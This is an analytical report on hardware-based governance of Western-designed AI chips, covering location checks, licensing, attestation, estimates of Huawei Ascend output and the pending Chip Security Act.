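# Governing Western-designed AI chips while Chinese chips stay ungoverned

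## The question, the chips and the mechanisms

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models in data centres. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and build controls into the chips. These features would let someone check which country a chip is in, stop it from working without a permit, or get proof of what it has been computing. American law can require them on chips that American firms design, but has no practical way to impose them on chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms design and make in China. The open question is whether putting the features only on Western-designed chips can still be useful as Chinese output grows, or whether it mostly sends buyers to chips without them.

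### Who makes the chips, and whom American law can bind

A handful of companies design AI chips. The largest, Nvidia, accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI hardware. Google, Amazon and AMD have their own lines, and so does Huawei, whose Ascend is the largest Chinese line. The Western designers send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Ascends come from a separate supply chain. Huawei got processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad until export controls tightened, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates. Chinese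 production now relies largely on SMIC, the country's leading foundry, which also makes chips for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

American export law applies to an Nvidia chip even if it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and never enters the United States. This is partly because Nvidia is an American company. It is also because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, claims authority over certain goods that foreigners make with American technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two tests for advanced chips. First, the chip must derive directly from listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment does; TSMC's plants meet that test. Second, someone in the deal must know that the chip is going to a listed country, or to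 a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever that company takes delivery.

This wording does not exempt factories in China. A Chinese plant that runs American machines could well meet the first test, so on paper the rule may cover Ascends too. But Huawei has less reason to comply than Nvidia. Nvidia needs American permission to sell abroad and has redesigned its products several times to fit American limits, as with the H20, a cut-down model for the Chinese market. Huawei does not depend on such permission when it sells a Chinese chip to a Chinese buyer.

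Washington can deny the Chinese supply chain its inputs. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, so a foundry needs a BIS licence to send them the chips it has made for them, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for foundries and packaging firms. Such measures can make Ascend chips scarcer, but they cannot put a location check into those that are still made.

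Comparing the two supplies requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. The H100's figure is just under 2,000 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches perhaps 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, so one 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e, and a thousand are worth about 800. The 910C figure is uncertain because Epoch AI could find no published 8-bit figure and doubled the 16-bit one. H100e is also a theoretical measure that leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e can perform quite differently in practice.

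### What the mechanisms can and cannot establish

Location verification means checking which country or region a chip is in. A chip could report its own GPS position, but about $200 of equipment can fake a GPS signal, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS prefers to measure how quickly the chip replies to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond and the message has to go there and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Tokyo gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,750 kilometres away, so no chip there could reply in under 17 milliseconds.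 A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a congested network can also cause delays. The method is still good enough for catching smugglers, since the regulator mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, and IAPS thinks it could be done with software alone for less than $1 million over several years. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that anyone who extracts the secret key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. Even a perfect location check also wouldn't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

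*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of offline licensing in which a regulator issues licences and a chip disables itself once it has used them all. The firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, checks for a licence without a live connection to the regulator. Petrie estimates that existing chips could get this check through an update within a year if they have three fairly common security features: they must refuse firmware that lacks a valid signature, refuse a return to older firmware, and keep a protected record in memory so that a licence cannot be used twice. Unlike a location check, licensing can stop a chip, although a smuggled chip keeps working until its licence runs out. Licensing alone does not reveal where the chip is or what it is computing, so the regulator has to learn that some other way before deciding whether to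 renew. A physical attack on the hardware can defeat firmware-based licensing, but Petrie suspects that smugglers would find it hard to repeat such an attack reliably on thousands of chips.

In workload attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, its software or the work it has performed, and an outsider checks the signature. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases this on the trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that protects code and data from outside interference. A developer could then prove how much computation a training run took, or which data went into it, without handing over the data. Some groundwork exists, since Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations. But commercial versions of these features do not normally have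 to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical possession of the hardware, and CNAS expected leading firms to need between 18 months and four years to harden them. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still reported "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms and no functional prototypes. Even with better engineering, attestation would cover only the chips in the scheme, so a developer could report one training run faithfully and do another on hardware outside it.

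### The objection, and three answers to it

Suppose governed chips supply 90 of every 100 units of the world's AI computing power. Customers abroad will regard a feature that lets a foreign government see or stop their machines as a defect, and some will switch to Huawei's Ascend chips if the price and performance are close enough. If they switch ten units' worth, coverage (the share of computing power that the regime reaches) falls from 90 percent to 80. Their money then pays for Huawei's next chip and gives programmers a reason to write software for it, which makes further switching easier. The customers with the most to hide, or the most to fear from Washington, switch first, so the regime loses the chips it was most meant to watch. If this continues long enough, the rule will bind only the companies of the country that made it.

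Supporters of chip governance have recognized part of the danger. CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching export controls risk the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, and proposed on-chip mechanisms as a more targeted alternative. Its plan also assumed that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would have to agree. That assumption grows weaker with each Huawei Ascend chip that can train a large model.

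The objection depends on China having spare chip output, or at least output that grows in response to demand. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a new feature on Nvidia's chips adds no Ascends in the short run and only changes who gets them. A good part of the dispute is therefore about Chinese manufacturing capacity, so the answer may change from year to year.

One defence is that a regime covering only Western chips can still be worth having. For many buyers, the alternative to a governed chip is a ban or a long wait for a licence, rather than the freely sold ungoverned chip that the objection assumes. IAPS argues that location checks could reduce the need for bans on whole countries, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that owners could use them as evidence that they have not passed their chips on. On this view, a governed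 chip can be sold where Washington would otherwise have blocked the sale. This works only if Washington relaxes its rules in return, and the mechanism does not oblige it to.

Another defence of governing only Western chips is that the same mechanisms could later help verify agreements between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe an additional processor that would make verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour, and they expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version that only checks location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and retrofit to existing chips. A government that waited for a treaty before starting would therefore be unable to verify it this way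 for two or three years. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists supply chains that the verifier distrusts among the severe, unsolved problems of on-chip verification, with the United States and China as the obvious case. Inspectors from either country would have little reason to believe claims made by a chip the other had designed. A working American scheme would help by showing that the engineering is possible, but Beijing would still have to trust the chips' claims.

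The last defence is that rules on Western-designed chips already reach the chips that matter most. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. If the main danger comes from the most capable models, and American companies train those on Western-designed chips, then the rules bind the frontier developers regardless of what Huawei sells. Opponents reply that such rules slow American developers while leaving their Chinese competitors alone. How serious this objection is depends on how close those competitors are and how dangerous one thinks the American developers' own work has become.

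### Which chips each purpose needs

Much of the disagreement comes from speaking of "coverage" without asking what the regime is for.

For stopping smuggling, the main aim of the Chip Security Act, the chips that matter are controlled Western-designed ones outside the United States. Huawei's Ascend chips in China are not contraband, so leaving them out does not make the check less accurate. But they do affect how much stopping smuggling would achieve. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Losing that supply would hurt China a great deal, but much less if Huawei could replace it.

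Enforcing rules on American developers involves a nearly separate set of chips, the ones on which those developers train and run their models. Many of these chips are never exported, so a rule attached to export licences would miss them. The developers often do not own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so some of the duties would have to fall on those companies. The set also has to include Google's own TPUs, even those it never sells. Location checks add little, because the location of a large American data centre is seldom in doubt. To know what the chips are doing, or to be able to stop them, the regulator needs attestation or licensing. Ascend chips matter only if a developer could move its work onto them.

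An international agreement to limit AI training is far more demanding. It needs to cover every large stock of AI chips on both sides, including Ascends and Cambricons, or else have a reliable upper bound on the chips it leaves out. Covering a high percentage of chips isn't enough by itself, because a forbidden training run needs a certain amount of computing power, not a certain share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it tracks had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 95 percent coverage would leave out a million H100e. Under a one-sided regime, the chips left out would include all those that China designs for itself.

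## Huawei's Ascend output and its share of the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On these figures, Huawei will produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Other published figures, for Huawei or for China as a whole, range from under 1 percent to 13 percent. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things, but analysts also disagree about Huawei's actual output, which they have to piece together from memory shipments, factory capacity and anonymous reports.

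### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry makes many identical dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing, on each round wafer. Some are defective. A packaging firm mounts the good ones beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some of these packages also fail. The Ascend 910C and the newer Ascend 950 each contain two dies. To estimate output, an analyst needs the number of wafers, the share of dies that work (the yield), the share of packages that work, and the supply of memory. The number of finished chips depends on whether dies or memory run out first.

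Yield depends heavily on die size. If defects fall at random over the wafer, the chance that a die has none is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies are good. With the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would be. The yield would be about 18 percent for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35 percent for the 950's, which are about 400 mm². The real numbers are probably better. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields below 50 percent at SMIC and 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of process. But the arithmetic explains why Huawei's 2026 chip contains less silicon than its 2025 chip and is slower on paper.

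Even with poor yields, memory limits Huawei's Ascend output more than the supply of dies does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. The study calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, but Chinese-made memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

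High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make well because its memory dies are stacked and wired together vertically. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes of it, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Since the end of 2024, American rules have barred Samsung and the other big suppliers from selling HBM to China. Chinese buyers anticipated the rules and stockpiled about 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and the deadline. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, after which Huawei has to rely on smuggled memory, Chinese HBM, or a chip that doesn't need HBM.

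### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips the available memory could fill. The 13 million stacks held about 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of this, or 166 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 of the 910C. Those chips hold 97 million gigabytes in total. If one package in five fails, Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes to make them, leaving 45 million. At the same failure rate, that is enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because it reasons that HBM smuggled in during 2025 spared part of the stockpile.

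The other two products are versions of the Ascend 950. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' input to a model, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has much faster memory and suits training better. The table's unit counts are Epoch AI's median estimates. The last column converts them to H100e, at about 0.8 per 910C and 0.5 per 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
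|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half the units are 950PRs, so the estimate depends heavily on that row. The 750,000 figure is a reported production target, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives the same number. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that its memory resembles LPDDR, a cheap type that China can make in large quantities. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes the memory on Huawei's 950PR card as HBM. Huawei also calls it HBM but doesn't say who makes it. If Epoch AI is wrong, it is hard to explain where the memory for 750,000 chips came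 from.

Epoch AI admits that the smuggling row is close to guesswork. Its analysts took the unusual rise in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumed that all of it came from illegal HBM, and divided by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte.

The row for Chinese HBM now looks too high. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already producing HBM in volume during 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer was doing so as of November. CXMT had sent samples of its HBM3E, a recent generation, to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Removing all 240,000 chips in that row would reduce Huawei's total by 120,000 H100e and leave it at about 3 percent of Nvidia's, so the estimate for 2026 still roughly holds. Forecasts for later years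 depend much more on CXMT.

### A quarter of the chips, a twenty-fifth of the computing power

Huawei's 2026 output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips. The average Nvidia chip is also more powerful, at 3.9 H100e compared with 0.6 for the average Ascend, or between six and seven times as much. Nvidia's total output therefore has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 runs much faster with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, and on that measure it is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations got nearly the same result from the two companies' published plans in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), with a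 gap of five times in late 2025 and 17 times in the second half of 2027.

Export controls explain much of this. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into bigger packages, but Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding, but no Ascend will use this technique before 2030. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with roughly the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 to arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200.

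Huawei compares better with Nvidia on other measures. The speed of running a trained model often depends less on how fast the chip does arithmetic than on how fast it reads its memory, and the 950DT reads its memory half as fast as a B300. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets about the same memory speed per dollar from either. Huawei also connects many more chips into one tightly linked system, with 384 in its current design and 8,192 in the next, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. That helps with some kinds of work, but in a system of thousands of chips, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested.

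Performance in use is harder to establish. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, somewhat less than its specifications imply. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it had to go back to Nvidia chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek has had more success running finished models on Ascends. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), a blog post that mostly relays Reuters reporting, DeepSeek released on 1 December the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model from Ascend 950s. Ascends may therefore become an adequate substitute for running chatbots well before they become one for training new models.

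### Why the published shares differ so much

Estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four on the number of chips alone. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 as its middle case and 800,000 as a case it called very aggressive. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000, matching the Council's aggressive case. Foreign parts account for much of the difference, because Huawei could keep assembling chips from TSMC dies and Samsung memory regardless of how much SMIC and CXMT produced.

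The pessimists about Huawei were still right that it is far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it would produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. For 2026, the Council put the share at just under 3 percent if Huawei makes one million chips and about 4 percent if it makes two million. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between those two scenarios.

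Patel and colleagues made a different mistake when they wrote in September 2025 that Huawei would not make one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory instead, but thought such chips were unsuitable for leading models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei then built the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and if Epoch AI is right, half of Huawei's output now avoids the HBM shortage this way. Forecasts that treat HBM as an absolute limit may therefore underestimate Huawei's output.

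Some estimates of Ascend output differ because "chip" can mean either a single die or the finished product. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei was planning as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. Each of the main Ascend models uses two dies, so that would make at most 800,000 finished chips.

The highest figure for China's share comes from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm. In *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), it forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's, and take about 13 percent of the world market. The Taiwanese *United Daily News*, in *Alarm Bells for Nvidia's Dominance* (2026), reported DIGITIMES's 1 December estimate of 15.8 million chips worldwide, which gives almost exactly the same share. But this method counts a 950PR the same as a B300, which has several times its computing power.

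Revenue gives a figure in between. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia sold 5.9 million chips at $40,000 each, it would take in $236 billion, and Huawei's revenue would be about 5 percent of that. But scarcity can raise revenue without adding computing power. The price of the 950PR reportedly rose about 20 percent after DeepSeek released a model designed for Ascends, which increased Huawei's share in dollars.

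At the low end, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei below 1 percent. It counts only the 750,000 newest chips and compares them with those of all Huawei's American competitors, while Epoch AI counts every Ascend and compares them with Nvidia's chips alone. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also compares Huawei with all American production. Feith cites its estimate for 2026 of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million from the United States.

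Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's therefore overstates China's share of the world's AI computing power. Counting other Chinese designers raises that share, but counting Google, Amazon and AMD lowers it by more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that a good year for Cambricon would add 12 percent to Huawei's computing power, while Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100 equivalents. That was 4.5 percent of Nvidia's 2.96 million but 2.9 percent of the total, which also included 976,000 from Google and more than 200,000 each from AMD and Amazon.

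If Nvidia keeps the 65.5 percent of the total that it had in that quarter, its 23 million H100e in 2026 imply a world output of roughly 35 million, and Huawei's share would be about 2.5 percent. Doubling Huawei's output to include the other Chinese designers, which is generous because most of their chips are weaker, gives about 5 percent. A rule that bound every American designer would then cover around 95 percent of the new computing power. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia will also become more misleading as Google grows. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of units to fall to 33 percent in 2027 and Google to ship more than 8 million chips, so Huawei could gain on Nvidia without increasing its share of world output.

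### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Chinese factories should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte will have grown to about 9 times, so its output would be about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would then be making about a million H100e a year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

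This forecast assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, and that Huawei gets around two-thirds of the output. The November reports on CXMT's yields suggest a slower start. Still, 1 percent is better taken as a floor than a prediction, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR and smuggled memory. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM in 2028 would lift Huawei to about 11 percent of Nvidia, but it would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

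Huawei has also sped up its product plans. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. The 960DT, which is meant for training, is due three quarters earlier than planned. If the 960PR does without HBM, as its predecessor apparently did, Huawei will comfortably exceed the 1 percent figure. However, releasing chips sooner doesn't increase the supply of memory or wafers, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up. Huawei is also working on its own HBM and will present a design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, though presenting a design is still far from producing it in volume.

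Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, more than half of what all the main designers together had sold by the end of 2025. The estimate optimistically assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also relies on a guess about the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Even this output would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, and a smaller share of what Nvidia makes in 2030.

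Bernstein, an investment research firm, is far more bullish and has forecast that China will have a surplus of AI chips by 2028. This conflicts with Epoch AI less than it seems to, because Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, and the two could balance while Huawei remained far behind Nvidia. Similarly, the analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to win nearly all of their home market, but that market is a modest part of the world's. A surplus could even come from weak demand. Of these forecasts, Bernstein's should still worry supporters of one-sided rules the most, since the objection to such rules depends on spare Chinese output.

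There was no sign of a surplus at the end of 2026. After Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented Nvidia chips in November, Tencent considered moving as much as half of a planned 30 billion yuan in Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar plans, according to Freedom Bunker. SMIC could not expand fast enough to serve them all, so analysts expected Chinese cloud companies to spend less on AI overall. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for a similar chip, so SMIC can't fill new orders quickly even when it has spare capacity. For now, a feature that drove buyers away from Nvidia would mostly lengthen the wait for Huawei's chips, although higher prices and firm orders help Huawei pay for its next factories.

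Chinese developers also still depend on American designs. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that the computing power available to China would grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews's *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026). The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This total is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The November restrictions should reduce the part that runs on American-designed chips. But if the estimate is even roughly right, rules on those chips could apply to more of China's computing power than Huawei supplies.

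### How much computing 4 percent is

So far Huawei looks like a minor producer, but 880,000 H100e can still perform a great many operations.

Suppose someone put all of Huawei's 2026 output to work on a single training run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Assume that the chips achieve 30 percent of their theoretical speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

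880,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^27 operations.

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any training run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A quarter of one year's Ascend output, equivalent to about 215,000 H100s, would be enough to match it.

The most important assumption is that all the chips are in one pool. Huawei delivers them over a year to many customers, including companies that compete with one another, and those customers use many of the chips to serve existing models. Blablová and Rahman made a similar calculation in 2025 and found that China's Ascends could in theory perform 10^28 operations in a year. They thought this would probably not produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to running models, and large Ascend clusters had a poor record of efficiency. The training runs that Huawei had disclosed used several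 thousand chips, while frontier runs used hundreds of thousands.

Making some of the other assumptions stricter doesn't change the result much. The 950PR is poorly suited to training, and leaving it out reduces the pool to about 500,000 H100e and the run to 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Also cutting efficiency to 15 percent, to allow for Huawei's software, gives about 6 × 10^26, still slightly more than the 2025 figure. But that pool consists mostly of 910Cs with foreign memory, and the stockpile of that memory is nearly gone. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects to be built with Chinese HBM would perform fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations even at 30 percent efficiency.

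*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the test should be whether China can gather enough chips for at least one company to match its American competitors, rather than how national totals compare. Beijing could direct a few hundred thousand Ascend chips to one developer if it were determined enough, but it would have to take them from firms that are already short of chips and then find engineers who could make them work together.

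The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, the record of 5 × 10^26 operations would have reached 2 × 10^27 by September 2026, and a run of that size would take every Ascend Huawei made that year. Pooling the Ascends therefore looks like a poor way to overtake the leading American developers, since it would use up the whole supply just to match them. But pooled Ascends could break an agreement that limited the size of training runs. If the limit were 5 × 10^26 operations, China could exceed it with a quarter of one year's Ascends, equivalent to about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, and inspectors who checked every Western chip in the world would not notice.

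## The Chip Security Act and what location checks on Western chips still achieve

Location checks can catch smuggled Nvidia chips without any control over Huawei's Ascends. The Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in December 2026, would require some form of check on advanced AI chips abroad. How much it can achieve depends mostly on how large smuggling is relative to Huawei's output, and on whether Chinese companies can get the same computing power legally.

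### The bill's path into the defence package

In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. He wanted a law to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May. The original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips.

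Later versions were milder. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extended the deadline to a year and accepted inspections or inventories instead of an electronic check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill. That version also includes the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment, according to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

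On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to keep all three bills in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. Her sources said the bills had changed very little in the negotiations and the text could come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The final wording has not been released, so the best guide to the Act is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and co-sponsor, offered in the House in June.

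### What the bill would require

The June text requires a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, or moved within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must reliably show whether the chip has been illegally diverted. Commerce has 210 days to tell Congress its plans, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the final rule will be due in December 2027, and 2028 will be the first full year of checks.

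The July 2025 draft covers chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which already apply to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, and in a few related categories. The June text's requirements don't apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. They also don't apply to any chips inside the United States, so regulators would learn nothing from the Act about what American developers do at home.

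The term "chip security mechanism" includes a signal exchanged between the chip and a trusted server, a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's site, and a statement from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce can ask for different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. A data centre in Malaysia might satisfy the law by letting someone count its servers, without any new feature in its chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce will need only ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people can review reports from other companies' inspectors but cannot visit many data centres themselves.

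The June text also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock that stops the chip outside an approved area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. It lacks the passages shown in the July 2025 markup about studying workload verification and ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips. The Act would thus do little to advance the attestation and licensing features that a limit on AI training would need. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

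The Act would also require Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative argument. The waiver clause doesn't define "sufficient volume", but an official would struggle to make that argument in 2026, when Huawei's output is around 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. By 2030 it could be easier. The waiver makes the one-sided rule less likely to backfire, since Commerce can drop the requirements if buyers start switching to Huawei's Ascend chips in large numbers. It also gives chip companies a reason to lobby for a waiver every year.

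### Timing a chip's reply

Unlike inspections, which depend on people at the site, a timed signal depends mainly on how fast signals can travel. Each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the server, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres.

Whether that is good enough depends on where the server is. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip on Hainan could not answer a server in Singapore in under 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, though it could be in any of several countries. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because China begins less than 150 kilometres away. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive in little more than one millisecond, and ordinary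 delays in network equipment could use up that time. Using several servers in different directions helps, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

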